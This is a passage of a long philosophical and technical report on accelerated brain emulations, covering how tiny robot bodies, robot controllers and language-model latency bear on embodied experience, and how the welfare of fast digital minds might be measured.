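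For a human body, the shortfall could be much larger. Bobbert (2013), in *Effects of Isometric Scaling on Vertical Jumping Performance*, shrank a computer model of human legs and muscles to a tenth of its length. By Hill's rule, pushing off for a jump should have taken a tenth of the time, but it took about a quarter. The height of the jump fell from 40 centimetres to 6, mainly because muscles pull more weakly when they shorten quickly. A mouse lemur of about the same weight jumps 33 centimetres, so its body must make up for its small size in ways a miniature human's does not. An emulation at k = 10 with the miniature human body would find that pushing off took about two and a half times as long as it expected.

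The muscles in Bobbert's model can shorten by at most 12.7 times their length per second, at any size. Shortening by a fifth of their length therefore takes at least 16 milliseconds, or 16 internal seconds at k = 1,000. Labonte, Bishop and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed* that this kind of limit governs the running speed of animals lighter than about 54 kilograms. A human body is close to that weight, so almost any shrinking takes it into the range where how fast muscle can shorten limits how fast the body can run.

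According to *Scaling the tail beat frequency and swimming speed in underwater undulatory swimming* (2023), the tail-beat frequency of large swimmers is inversely proportional to their length, as Hill's rule predicts, but small swimmers beat their tails more slowly than this. *How fast do living organisms move* (2015) finds that top speed is roughly proportional to length across nearly all running and swimming organisms, so small animals cover about as many body lengths per second as large ones.

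A body for an accelerated mind would therefore need artificial motors. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, notes that smaller machines can generally operate faster, and gives the example of kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside cells at up to 200 steps per second. A person takes two steps per second, so kinesin is only a hundred times quicker despite being tens of millions of times smaller, and a motor's speed must depend on more than its size. A mind at k = 1,000 would see kinesin take one step every five internal seconds.

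With suitable motors, an emulation with a tiny body could react better than any animal. In *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits*, Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues (2026) model how quickly mammals can correct a stumble. A one-kilogram mammal in their model needs about 199 milliseconds to do this by continuously sensing and adjusting, but at a sprint its foot is in the air for only about 148 milliseconds. They find that slow nerve signals limit mammals of every size more than weak muscles do, and that a movement planned in advance can be two to four times faster. An emulation's signals don't have to travel along real nerves, so it could correct a movement while making it.

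### A thousandth of normal gravity

We can estimate what the tiny body's surroundings would be like for the mind controlling it by scaling our units to match its size and speed. At k = 1,000, a millimetre counts as a metre and a millisecond as a second. Speeds stay the same in these units because distance and time have changed by the same factor. But gravity is an acceleration, which is distance divided by time squared, so it becomes a thousand times weaker, at 0.0098 metres per second squared instead of 9.8. An astronaut would feel about the same gravity on an asteroid 30 kilometres across.

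This is a big improvement on leaving the body at full size, where gravity would seem a million times weaker. If a tiny emulation dropped a scale model of a cup from one millimetre, the cup would land after 14 internal seconds. An ordinary cup dropped from one metre would still take 7.5 internal minutes to land, and the emulation could not catch it, because the cup would weigh millions of times as much as its body.

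Walking would be one of the first skills to fail. Labonte and colleagues explain that a walking animal repeatedly falls forward and rises again, gaining speed as it falls and losing it as it rises, so its natural pace depends on gravity and grows with the square root of its size. For the tiny emulation, that pace would be 32 times slower than it remembered. If it pushed off as hard as usual, it would leave the ground and take a long time to come down.

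Making the body even smaller wouldn't solve this. For falls to take their usual internal time at k = 1,000, the body would have to be a million times smaller than a person, about the size of a bacterium. By Hill's rule, its limbs would then be a thousand times too quick for its mind, so no single size gets both falls and limb speed right. An engineer could instead keep the body a thousand times smaller than a person and put it and its surroundings in a centrifuge at a thousand times normal gravity, which ordinary laboratory centrifuges can exceed. This would fix falling and walking, but not the problems with light, air or water.

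### Thirteen degrees of blur

Light spreads out as it passes through a small opening, which limits the detail any eye or camera can resolve. The smallest resolvable angle is about 1.22 λ/D radians, where λ is the light's wavelength and D is the width of the opening. For green light and a human pupil 3 millimetres wide, this is about 0.013 degrees. For a pupil a thousand times narrower, at 3 micrometres, it is about 13 degrees. If two emulations a thousandth of human size stood a millimetre apart, the equivalent of a metre, each would see the other's face as roughly a single blur.

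The view would also be dark. A pupil a thousand times narrower has a millionth of the area, and an internal moment at k = 1,000 lasts a thousandth as long on the clock, so the eye would collect a billionth as much light per internal moment as a human eye does. Midday sunshine would look about as dim as an overcast, moonless night does to us. An engineer could recover much of the loss by making each light sensor cover a 13-degree patch, since the eye couldn't resolve finer detail anyway. Each patch would then receive about a thousandth of the light that a point in a human's view receives, and sunshine would look about as bright as a dimly lit room does to us.

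The same calculations for other speeds, with the body always k times smaller than a person's, show how quickly sight gets worse:

| Speed factor | Height of body | Apparent gravity | Internal time for a cup to fall one metre at the body's scale | Smallest visible angle | Light per internal moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 metres | Normal | 0.45 seconds | 0.013 degrees | Normal |
| 10 | 17 centimetres | 1/10 | 1.4 seconds | 0.13 degrees | 1/1,000 |
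| 100 | 1.7 centimetres | 1/100 | 4.5 seconds | 1.3 degrees | 1/1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 millimetres | 1/1,000 | 14 seconds | 13 degrees | 1/1,000,000,000 |

At k = 10, the emulation could still make out something a quarter as wide as the full Moon, and objects would fall about three times too slowly. A person could probably get used to that. At k = 1,000,000, the pupil would be far narrower than a wavelength of visible light and couldn't form an image.

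The tiny emulation could get a sharp picture by using a full-sized camera on a nearby wall. But the camera couldn't turn as fast as the emulation's head, so looking around would again involve long waits. A ring of fixed cameras could avoid the waits if a computer combined their images to show what the emulation would see from where it stood. The emulation's view would then be largely virtual, even though its body was physical.

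### Wind, water and voices

Hanson notes that winds would seem stronger to a millimetre-tall emulation. Wind pushes on a body's surface, and shrinking a body reduces its surface less than its weight, so a breeze would push a thousand times harder relative to the emulation's weight. A rising draught of about two metres per second can hold up a drizzle drop weighing 70 micrograms, and could probably carry the emulation away.

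Water would behave even more strangely. Surface tension pulls along the edge of a wet patch, so its force shrinks only in proportion to length. By a rough calculation, the pull around one wet fingertip could support about five times the emulation's weight. With motors as strong for their size as human muscle, the emulation could still pull its finger free, but it couldn't pour tea from a cup a tenth of a millimetre tall, because the tea would cling to the sides however far the cup tipped.

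Sound would partly return to normal, since its speed is the same in the emulation's own units. With a head a thousand times smaller, the delay between the two ears would return to its usual length in internal time, so the emulation could again tell where sounds came from. Two tiny emulations could talk to each other in voices a thousand times higher than ours, which we couldn't hear, but ordinary people would still speak far too slowly for them.

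### Same pace, different laws

With a tiny body and fast enough motors, an emulation can turn its head, reach out and feel a surface within about one internal second. If an accelerated mind loses experience because the results of its actions come too late, such a body should restore much of that experience, at least when the emulation interacts with things its own size.

But for O'Regan and Noë, what an experience is like depends on the particular laws by which sensation changes with movement, and many of these laws would be different for a small body. The laws for shape would stay the same, because geometry is the same at any size. The laws for softness could too. A material's stiffness doesn't depend on the size of the piece, so a sponge scaled down along with its pores would compress by the usual fraction when the emulation squeezed it with its proportionally weaker grip. Heaviness, wetness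 and most of sight would follow different laws. On the sensorimotor theory, the emulation's experience of these things should therefore differ from its original's, even though the loop runs at the right speed.

We can't learn whether that is so from small animals, because none of them has a human mind that learned its skills in a body a thousand times larger. They are still good evidence about how small bodies move, and some of them also resolve faster flicker than people do.

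Different laws needn't mean less experience. Astronauts spend months almost weightless and still have experiences, although they have to relearn how to move. The tiny emulation could also relearn quickly in clock time. If adapting to its new body were about as hard as adapting to inverting glasses, it would need six to ten internal days of looking around and handling things, which is 9 to 14 clock minutes at k = 1,000. But practice wouldn't bring back details that its eyes couldn't resolve.

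The programmer of a matched virtual world can give cups their usual weight, let tea pour and make faces sharp, because a simulation doesn't have to obey the diffraction limit. The tiny body loses most of this but keeps contact with physical things. Someone who thinks experience depends on familiar sensorimotor laws should prefer the virtual world, while an enactivist who doubts that virtual objects count as a world has a reason to prefer the tiny body.

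## What do today's robots and simulated agents imply?

Robot engineers already have to connect controllers to worlds that run at a different speed from the controllers. Their designs show how much mismatch a loop between sensing and movement can take before it stops working, and we can learn from this even if no robot has experiences. A robot in training often practises in a simulated world that runs much faster than real time. When a robot is at work, the large model that directs it usually computes too slowly to keep up with its body. In some tests, the simulated world stops until the model has chosen its next action.

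### Years of practice in a few hours

A robot learning to walk by trial and error on a real floor would take a very long time and break often, so engineers usually let it practise in simulation. The robotics company Figure said it had collected "years worth of simulated demonstrations in a few hours", Lee reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026). Figure then moved the trained controller to a real robot, which walked without further adjustment. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes an older controller called HOVER, a small neural network that coordinates a humanoid robot's motors. Its simulator ran 10,000 times faster than real time, so a year of practice took about 53 minutes.

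Simulators of this kind typically run thousands of copies of a robot side by side and add up their practice, so a 10,000-fold speedup doesn't mean that one simulated robot lived at 10,000 times normal speed. *A two pound robot duck ran 4,096 parallel practice sessions* (Rojas, 2026) describes one robot trained this way. If HOVER's simulator had also run 4,096 copies, each would have gone only about 2.4 times faster than real time. A single accelerated mind needs one simulation to run fast, which is much harder because no step can start until the previous one finishes.

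These simulators do support the claim that a matched world preserves a skill. In simulation, the controller and its world advance through the same simulated time. A controller that sends 50 commands per simulated second sends 50 per clock second in a real robot, so it slows down by the same factor as its surroundings. Figure's robot could still walk after this change, as the equations for the loop predict when every rate changes together. Nobody leaves the controller running at the simulator's speed in an ordinary robot, so the transfer is not direct evidence about a fast mind in a slow world.

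The transfer often fails, though. Lee notes that the method works less well for many tasks other than walking. Engineers call the difference between the simulation and the real world the sim-to-real gap. A simulator may get friction or the way cloth folds slightly wrong, and the controller learns these mistakes along with the rest of the simulator's physics.

Some of these mistakes concern timing. Suppose a controller learned to steer a simulated camera with a delay of 20 milliseconds, but the real camera responds after 60. The product of gain and delay, which determines whether a tracker settles or overshoots, is then three times what it was in training. Speeding up only the controller to k = 3 would also triple the product. Engineers often guard against such errors by randomly varying friction, weights and delays during training, so that the controller learns to cope with a range of them.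 An emulation could likewise prepare for a slow body by practising in virtual bodies with many different delays.

A recent system, *SuperMimic*, does much of its practice without even a simulated world. It trains a neural network to predict how a humanoid's body will respond to commands, and the controller practises on the predicted sequences. The system then collects new data in an ordinary simulator to correct the predictions. After three hours on one processor, the controller outscored one that had trained for seven days on 128 processors, and it also worked on a real robot. This resembles Clark's account of the predicting brain, in which a model learned from the world can stand in for the world for a while. An accelerated mind could rehearse a movement in imagination while it waited for its arm to move, but *SuperMimic* practises on short sequences and repeatedly checks its predictions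 against the simulator.

### Models that are slower than the world

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Larger models usually take longer to respond, and a robot that waits too long between commands can drop things or fall over, so engineers often give the robot a slow part and a fast part. In Figure's Helix system, announced in February 2025, a large model interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. A smaller network uses the large model's latest output to send 200 commands a second to the motors, so the robot makes between 22 and 29 small adjustments per update.

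Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, also from 2025, took about a quarter of a second to turn a camera image into a set of commands. Each set covered a short stretch of movement, which let the robot carry out 50 commands a second. But these commands didn't account for anything that happened after the camera took the image.

The robot can also move while the model works out what comes next. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a method for joining the old movement to the new one. The method fixes the commands that the robot will carry out before the model finishes, and the model fills in the rest so that the movement continues without pauses or jerks. But the robot still can't respond to an event until the model has processed an image of it. The simulated flies that replayed recorded leg movements, and almost never reached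 the food, are an extreme case of the same problem.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model in November 2026. The model completes tasks 20 to 30% faster than the company's earlier baseline, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled a humanoid's arms and hands. The robot sorted car parts with 96% success. As 凤凰网 points out, the company did not disclose how long the task took or how fast the line was moving, so we can't tell whether the robot kept a human pace. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, another reasoning model in the series can respond in under a second, which robots need to operate safely.

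General-purpose language models are slower still, but they have become surprisingly good at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an index in which two of them ranked above every specialised robot controller in November 2026, though it calls robots "still slow". Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026) tested one of these models, GPT-6 Astra, on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 90% of the harder trials, compared with 30% for conventional control software, but only after adjustments for its delays.

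*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints directly in real time would take about 83 decisions a second. It reports that language models answering without reasoning first made one decision every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The next table compares these delays with the time a cup takes to fall.

| Controller | Time per update or response | How far a dropped cup falls in that time |
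|---|---|---|
| Helix, small network | 5 milliseconds | 0.1 millimetres |
| Rate needed to control a legged robot's joints | 12 milliseconds | 0.7 millimetres |
| Helix, large model | 110 to 140 milliseconds | 6 to 10 centimetres |
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | 250 milliseconds | 31 centimetres |
| Language models in the Anthropic tests | 2.5 to 5 seconds | It has already landed |

Bostrom's fast mind had time for a nap while a teacup fell, but a language model may not have chosen its first response by the time the cup has broken.

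Speeding up the language models by a factor of 200 to 400 would close the gap in computation. But Isola notes in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that part of the delay comes from the internet, since these models usually run in distant data centres. If a round trip took 50 milliseconds and the model had to see each result before sending its next command, it could act at most 20 times a second, however fast it ran. An accelerated mind would have the same problem, since almost all of its delay would come from outside it.

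### Who is in the loop?

Splitting a robot's control into slow and fast parts also moves the closest contact with the world out of the large model. Berman and colleagues had language models steer a four-legged robot through a pretrained walking controller. The model set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the controller decided where to put its feet. The model could use the way turning left shifts the view to the right, but it did not use the laws that connect a leg's movement to the pressure on a foot.

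An accelerated mind could use the same arrangement in reverse. It might ask for a cup, leave a human-speed controller to manage the arm, and think about something else until the cup arrived. The controller could keep the arm stable and spare the mind many tedious corrections. But an enactivist would notice that the mind was now requesting the cup more than reaching for it. The robot as a whole would still be tightly coupled to the cup, but the mind whose experience is in question would be much less so.

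The mind would also have to resist interfering with its controller. Berman and colleagues let language models accept, change or replace the movements that a vision-language-action model proposed for a robot arm. On familiar tasks, every language model made the results worse than the arm's own model got alone. One of the strongest, Claude Mythos Preview, did worse than two older models because it overruled good proposals too often. An emulation at k = 1,000 would have far more time to second-guess its controller. But on unfamiliar tasks, where the arm's own model always failed, the stronger language models helped somewhat.

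### Worlds that wait

A simulator can accommodate slow models by pausing while they compute. Strands Agents' *Robots Sim*, a software library for testing robot controllers, has a mode in which the simulation advances by a batch of steps, then the model receives a new view of the scene and outputs new instructions. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation between decisions whenever a model controlled the joints directly. Otherwise, many of the tests would have shown only that the models were too slow.

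Even with unlimited time for each decision, the models did badly at direct control. None ever made the humanoid stand up from the floor, and the best success rate for moving kitchen objects with a robot arm was 5.5%. Giving the models more reasoning before they acted made little difference to most results, and Berman and colleagues suspect that it sometimes got in the way of quick reactions. So speed was not the models' only problem. Having plenty of time to think between events would not give an accelerated mind a skill it lacked.

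Berman and colleagues also point out that pausing the world while the model decides what to do matters much less for an arm fixed to a table than for a robot on legs. Moving a plate depends mainly on laws of geometry, since the plate stays where it is while the model decides how to grip it. Staying upright depends on laws of timing, because a robot that is losing its balance keeps falling while the model decides.

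Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The models could practise each task five times and keep the notes and code they wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

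The scores alone don't show whether the simulated world stopped while the models computed. If it kept going, the 61 successes show that Astra could deal with a world at ordinary speed, perhaps by writing programs that carried out the movements. If it stopped, they show that Astra could choose suitable actions in a suitable order, but not that it could do so in time. The difference matters little for chess or the abacus, where nothing changes while a model computes. An attempt at the toy piano succeeded if the last keys pressed matched the melody, so a player might pass even with five seconds between notes. The difference matters more for pouring water through a coffee filter, because unless the world stops, the water keeps running while the model decides when to stop pouring. The task allowed no more than 5% of the water to spill.

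Stopping the world while the mind thinks also changes the coupling between them, because they take turns instead of affecting each other continuously. Taking turns can't be the whole objection for anyone who accepts virtual worlds, because digital simulations, including those of the flies, also do it. It matters more whether thinking takes any of the world's time. If an emulation hesitates for an internal second in a matched world, the cup has a second to fall, but if the world stops, the emulation can hesitate for a year and find the cup exactly where it was. Its hesitation then has no effect on anything, which removes one of the ordinary ways a mind and its surroundings affect each other.

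An extremely fast mind in the physical world would be in nearly the same position, because the world would barely change while it thought. At k = 1,000,000, a cup that someone has just let go of falls about 18 nanometres during one internal minute.

The resemblance ends once the mind acts. In a test that waits for the model, the model typically does nothing while the robot moves, and its next input shows the result. An accelerated mind keeps running and has to live through the whole movement. An engineer could avoid this by pausing the mind until the arm reached the cup, so that the result would seem to come at once, as it does for a language model. But pausing reduces the advantage of being fast. A mind at k = 1,000 that spent 99.9% of its time paused would do no more thinking per clock hour than an ordinary person.

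### Habits that have to be repeated

None of these robots was built to meet enactivist standards. In *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2022) object that engineers judge robots by how well they solve problems that somebody else has set. Even a bottle lid solves a problem in that sense, since it prevents spills. A living thing's problems are its own because it will cease to exist if it doesn't deal with them. Egbert and Barandiaran want to build robots that also have something of their own to maintain, though the robots need not be made of living cells.

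Their robots maintain a habit. The controller records how the robot has moved in each situation it has sensed, and when a similar situation comes up, it tends to repeat the movement. Each repetition strengthens the pattern, which fades if the robot stops repeating it. The habit is therefore like a living thing in a very simple way, since it lasts only as long as it keeps causing its own repetition. In simulation, robots developed several such habits without being given a task. Habits formed with a visual sensor resembled one another more than they resembled habits formed with a hearing sensor, which fits the sensorimotor theorists' claim that each sense has its own laws.

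In *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, Woolford and Egbert (2022) connected several habits into a network. A movement grew stronger if it reliably led to a situation where the next habit could begin, and weaker if it didn't. Their robot learned to tell objects apart by making random movements and repeating those that kept the network going, without a separate score for success. On this account, an action can be good or bad for a pattern of activity even when it doesn't affect the body's survival, or harms the body. Smoking is a human example, though the paper doesn't use it.

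This partly answers enactivists who think that nothing can matter to a system that isn't alive. But Woolford and Egbert supplied the network's structure in advance, so the robot maintained an organisation that it had not created. And neither model was meant to show that a robot with habits has experiences.

Egbert and Barandiaran's account of habits sets no minimum speed, but a habit has to recur before it fades, so the relation between those two rates matters. In an emulated brain, habits fade by the mind's clock, while a habit that involves the outside world recurs by the world's clock. Suppose, for illustration, that an unused habit loses half its strength in a week, and that an emulation has the habit of greeting a neighbour who walks past every morning. At human speed, the habit loses about 9% of its strength between greetings. At k = 10, the neighbour passes once every ten internal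 days, and only 37% of the habit's strength is left each time. At k = 1,000, the gap is more than two and a half internal years, and the habit is gone before the next greeting.

If sensorimotor habits are part of what makes an agent, an accelerated mind in an ordinary world could gradually lose that part of itself, even though it started with all of its original's skills. A matched world would preserve the agent, because the neighbour would pass once every internal day. The emulation could instead form new habits that it could repeat at its own pace, but most of these would be habits of thought, and they might slowly replace the original agent with another. Human memories often last much longer than a week, and some skills survive decades without practice, so a real emulation might keep its old habits far longer than this calculation implies.

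### An algorithm in a robot

Some biologists and philosophers would say that no robot of this kind is an agent. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that a computer program has no agency even when it controls a physical body. A cell needs its genes to make the enzymes that read those genes, so nothing in the cell corresponds to software that could run on different hardware. In a robot, engineers rather than the program supply the cameras and motors, along with the rules that turn camera signals into numbers and numbers into movements. Engineers also supply the goals, directly or through the training data.

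Jaeger thinks algorithms can't have cognition or become conscious in the way humans are, because a program, unlike a cell, doesn't have to work to stay in existence. Someone can store it, delete it and load it again years later without affecting how well it runs, so nothing is at stake for it.

The recent successes of language models with robots don't refute this argument, because it concerns where a system's goals and body come from, not how well the system performs. An emulation is a harder case for the argument, because its goals would come from a living person rather than a programmer, and it might care a great deal whether anyone deleted it. Jaeger could answer that these are only copies of a living thing's concerns, which the computer does nothing to sustain. But an emulated person who feared deletion would behave as though something were at stake, and the argument was supposed to settle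 whether that fear was real.

Jaeger's argument does not depend on speed. He mentions in a footnote that the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has no clock and only moves from one state to the next, but says this makes no difference to his argument. If he is right, an emulation lacks agency at any speed and in any world.

Engineers can pause a simulation, or any other program, without changing what it computes, because its next state depends on its present state and its input, not on how long the computer takes to get there. Someone who believes that experience depends only on such steps has no reason to think clock time matters to it. A legged robot is different because its next input depends on how far it tipped while its program was running.

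### A model of one's own effects

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues take a more permissive view. They adopt the working hypothesis that running the right computations is enough for consciousness, and list properties that scientific theories of consciousness treat as important. A system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness, though no single property proves that it is conscious. Two of the properties are agency and embodiment. A system has agency in their sense if it learns from feedback and chooses its outputs to pursue goals, especially when it can respond flexibly to competing goals. It is embodied if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses that model in perception or control.

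This notion of embodiment is close to the sensorimotor theorists' idea of know-how, but it requires neither life nor a physical body. Butlin and colleagues suggest that AdA, an agent trained in a virtual world, may be a better candidate for embodiment than PaLM-E, a model that controlled physical robots. Controlling motors is not enough, because a system might respond to its camera without tracking which changes it caused.

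The definition can also classify a system in training differently from the robot it produces. *SuperMimic* trains its controller using a model of how a humanoid's commands affect its body. If the finished robot runs only the controller, it may move well without retaining any such model to use while it moves.

Butlin and colleagues don't say how quickly an output has to affect an input. An emulation could therefore remain embodied at k = 1,000 with an ordinary robot body, as long as it had an accurate model of what its actions would do. It wouldn't have one immediately after the change of speed, because its brain would still expect the camera to turn from the cup to a face as quickly as a human eye. Once it had learned the new delays, it would meet the condition again, however long it had to wait to see the face.

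## How much is an accelerated hour worth if experience needs a world?

An emulation that runs for one clock hour at k = 1,000 does about six weeks of human processing. If it seems to be in pain throughout, whoever is responsible for it needs to know whether that is an hour of pain or six weeks of it. Enactivism allows a third answer, that there is no pain at all.

### Whose clock counts?

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate the problem with an uploaded criminal whom a court sentences to four years in prison. At k = 1,000, four years on the court's clock would be 4,000 internal years, while four internal years would take about 35 hours on the court's clock. They also ask whether a fast mind's pain is more urgent than a human's, since the fast mind experiences more pain during each second of delay.

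"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" proposes, without arguing for it, the principle of subjective rate of time, which holds that where the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective length is what counts. Subjective length here depends on how fast the mind's processes run, not on how long something seems to take. A stimulant can make thoughts race without making brain cells compute faster, whereas an upload on a faster computer goes through all its mental processes in less time.

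Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume that the upload is sentient and that its experience keeps pace with its processing. An enactivist could accept their principle but reject the second assumption, because the principle covers how to measure experiences and doesn't determine how many the upload has.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) apply the principle to resources. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Speed is one of nine ways they list for a digital mind to become one, along with cheap copying, low living costs and more intense pleasures.

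But Shulman and Bostrom, like Hanson, expect hardware costs to rise almost in proportion to speed, so one emulation at k = 1,000 would need about as much computing power as a thousand at human speed. Either way, the computer would produce a thousand internal hours per clock hour. Speed mainly changes who gets those hours, by letting someone who already exists have more life. Shulman and Bostrom note that this is especially important on moral views that give priority to existing people.

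*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) focuses on the number of individuals and treats the scale of their welfare as a separate question. A simple headcount would count the thousand slow emulations as a thousand minds and the fast one as a single mind, even if the total amount of experience is the same.

### Does felt time multiply welfare?

The philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, doubts that experiences have a built-in felt length. He imagines a choice between two one-hour sessions of equally intense pain, one with all the processing in your brain running twice as fast. Intuitively, you should choose the normal-speed session, because the sped-up hour would be like two ordinary hours. But Lee thinks the nearest thing to a built-in length is how long an experience seems in retrospect, and he accepts that this makes it hard to say how much pain someone has had.

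In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen argues that no known theory of felt duration makes it plausible that felt duration multiplies welfare. On one theory, time feels slow when our thoughts speed up relative to outside events. For example, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour reported that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen finds this theory attractive, but sees no reason why a pain should be worse because the sufferer's other thoughts speed up.

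An accelerated mind would feel that time was slow because its surroundings ran slower than it did. If the world sped up to match, cups would seem to fall at their usual pace and nothing would feel slow. But people who count internal time would still credit the mind with a thousand hours, so they must care about something other than a feeling that time is dragging.

On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it contains more of them. Mogensen finds only one general reason why extra frames would make a pain worse. If people are briefly unconscious between frames, packing the frames closer together would fill more of each clock hour with pain. When each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, closing the gaps completely multiplies the pain by 1 + y/x. If, for illustration, frames last 30 milliseconds and gaps last 70, the pain could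 become at most 3.3 times worse. A thousandfold increase would require ordinary people to be unconscious for 99.9% of their waking lives. If the frames shrank as the mind sped up, which seems likely for an emulation, the total pain might not increase at all.

Mogensen thinks much the same objection applies to an enactivist theory by the philosopher Simon Prosser, which explains felt time by the possibilities for action that someone perceives in a given interval. If the theory were right and only bodily actions counted, an accelerated mind's felt time would hardly speed up in an ordinary world, because an ordinary body can do no more in a clock second at k = 1,000 than at k = 1. In a matched world, felt time would speed up a thousandfold.

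Many people find a thought experiment more persuasive. Suppose tiny probes record everything in a woman's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, computers simulate that life at different speeds, some taking decades and others less than an hour. Each simulated person has the same experiences and can't tell how fast the computer is running, so it seems their lives must all feel equally good.

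Mogensen replies that two experiences can be impossible to tell apart without being equally bad. The example is a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for either one second or two. We can pair every instant of the shorter pain with an instant of the longer one that feels the same, but the longer pain is surely worse. This is a good reply to the argument from indistinguishability, but it doesn't support clock time over internal time. If the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, the two-second pain also lasts twice as long in internal time.

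In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of the paper, Mogensen responds to the argument that felt duration should perhaps matter in the same way as felt intensity. When someone touches a hot stove, we care about how intense the pain feels, not how hot the stove is. Mogensen says the proper comparison is between how long the hand stays on the stove and how long the pain lasts. We should care about how long the pain lasts, but we can still measure that in clock time.

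One reader of the summary pointed out that slowing a processor's clock lengthens the pauses between signals without slowing the signals themselves. Those pauses may matter no more than time spent unconscious. If so, the slow simulation contains no more experience than the fast one. This argument wouldn't apply to a computer that was faster because its signals travelled faster.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft based on a master's thesis, replies at length to an earlier version of Mogensen's paper. It accepts that felt time depends on the speed of thought, but distinguishes the thoughts a person has from the mental activity that makes up the person. If only the thoughts speed up, the person's mind races. If the underlying activity speeds up too, the world seems to slow down, and on this account the person has more well-being or suffering per clock second. The draft presents its theory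 as tentative. In its most powerful example, hardly anyone would choose half a second of agony that feels like a million years over one ordinary second of it.

Mogensen gives a 10–30% chance that differences between animals in the rate of experience matter morally, but describes these views as not very stable. The researcher Jason Schukraft had put the chance at 70%. Mogensen thinks we should also give fast digital minds significantly less weight than we otherwise might. But when k is large, even a small chance that internal time is the right measure adds a lot to the expected value of an hour. Someone who gave a 20% chance to internal time and 80% to clock time would value a clock hour at k = 1,000 as 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1, or about 201 ordinary hours. This assumes that an ordinary hour is worth the same on both views.

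### One clock hour at k = 1,000

The next table applies the main views to an emulation that runs for one clock hour at k = 1,000. Every row except the last assumes that the emulation would have ordinary experiences if it ran at human speed. The numbers are this report's calculations from the views, not figures published by their defenders.

| View | Ordinary body and world | Matched world |
|---|---|---|
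| Internal time settles the matter | 1,000 hours of experience | 1,000 hours |
| Experience needs a live exchange at a suitable pace | Possibly none | 1,000 hours |
| Experience continues, but its quality depends on the exchange | 1,000 hours, perhaps much poorer | 1,000 ordinary hours |
| Welfare depends on clock time | Counts as 1 hour | Counts as 1 hour |
| Experience needs a living body | None | None |

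The "possibly none" in the second row depends on a minimum pace that no enactivist has specified, and dreams suggest that experience can continue for a while without a live exchange. The third row is easier to defend, but it makes the value of the hour depend on what the emulation can do and perceive.

An emulation could enjoy some good things at its own pace, such as working through a proof or remembering a holiday, without any help from the world. But friendship with an ordinary human would develop at the human's pace, and a wish to see a garden grow would take a season of clock time to satisfy.

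Suppose thought and memory supply half the value of an ordinary good hour. If the emulation lost everything else, its thousand hours would be worth 500 ordinary ones. If boredom and loneliness took away slightly more than thought and memory supplied, so that each hour was worth −0.1, the total would be −100. A modest change in average quality can therefore turn a large benefit into a large harm.

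### Paying for a world

Simulating a matched world uses computing power that could otherwise run more minds. If the world takes c times as much computing power as the mind, a given computer supports 1/(1 + c) as many experienced hours as it would without the world. If the world takes half as much as the mind, that fraction is two-thirds, so a computer that could run the mind alone for 1,500 internal hours could run the mind and its world for 1,000.

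The world is worth its cost if an hour without it would be worth less than two-thirds of an hour with it. This holds if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the mind would experience nothing without the world, even if any hours it did experience would be just as good. Neither comparison includes the price of giving the mind a robot body in the ordinary world.

A matched world takes less computation per mind when several minds share it. If ten emulations live in a room that takes half as much computation to simulate as one mind, the computer supports about 95% as many hours as it would without the room. Each emulation still needs its own simulated body, however, and if human bodies are like the simulated flies' bodies, simulating them may reach the limits of the hardware before simulating the brains does.

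### Seven years in a weekend

If an engineer goes home for a 60-hour weekend and leaves an emulation running at k = 1,000, it spends nearly seven internal years alone. If it called for help and somebody answered one clock minute later, it would have waited almost 17 internal hours.

If internal time counts, this could be one of the worst things that has ever happened to anyone. If clock time counts, it is a weekend of suffering, which could still be terrible because Mogensen accepts that expecting pain to get worse, or dwelling on it, can make it more intense. On the strongest enactivist view, there may be nobody suffering. Relying on that view would be dangerous, especially when the owner would save money if it were true.

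Asking the emulation on Monday wouldn't settle this, because its brain model would have stored memories of seven lonely years whether or not anyone had experienced them. It would describe them with equal conviction in either case.

Moving the emulation to a matched world would help only if that world were a decent place to live. On the strongest enactivist view, a matched prison could be worse than an ordinary one, because it would restore the emulation's ability to suffer. Pausing the emulation, or slowing it to k = 1, is safer and saves computing power. But an emulation happily absorbed in its thoughts would lose 999 internal hours for every clock hour at human speed. It would therefore be better to let the emulation choose its own speed, using a control that doesn't rely on its slow body.

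### Creating minds and protecting them

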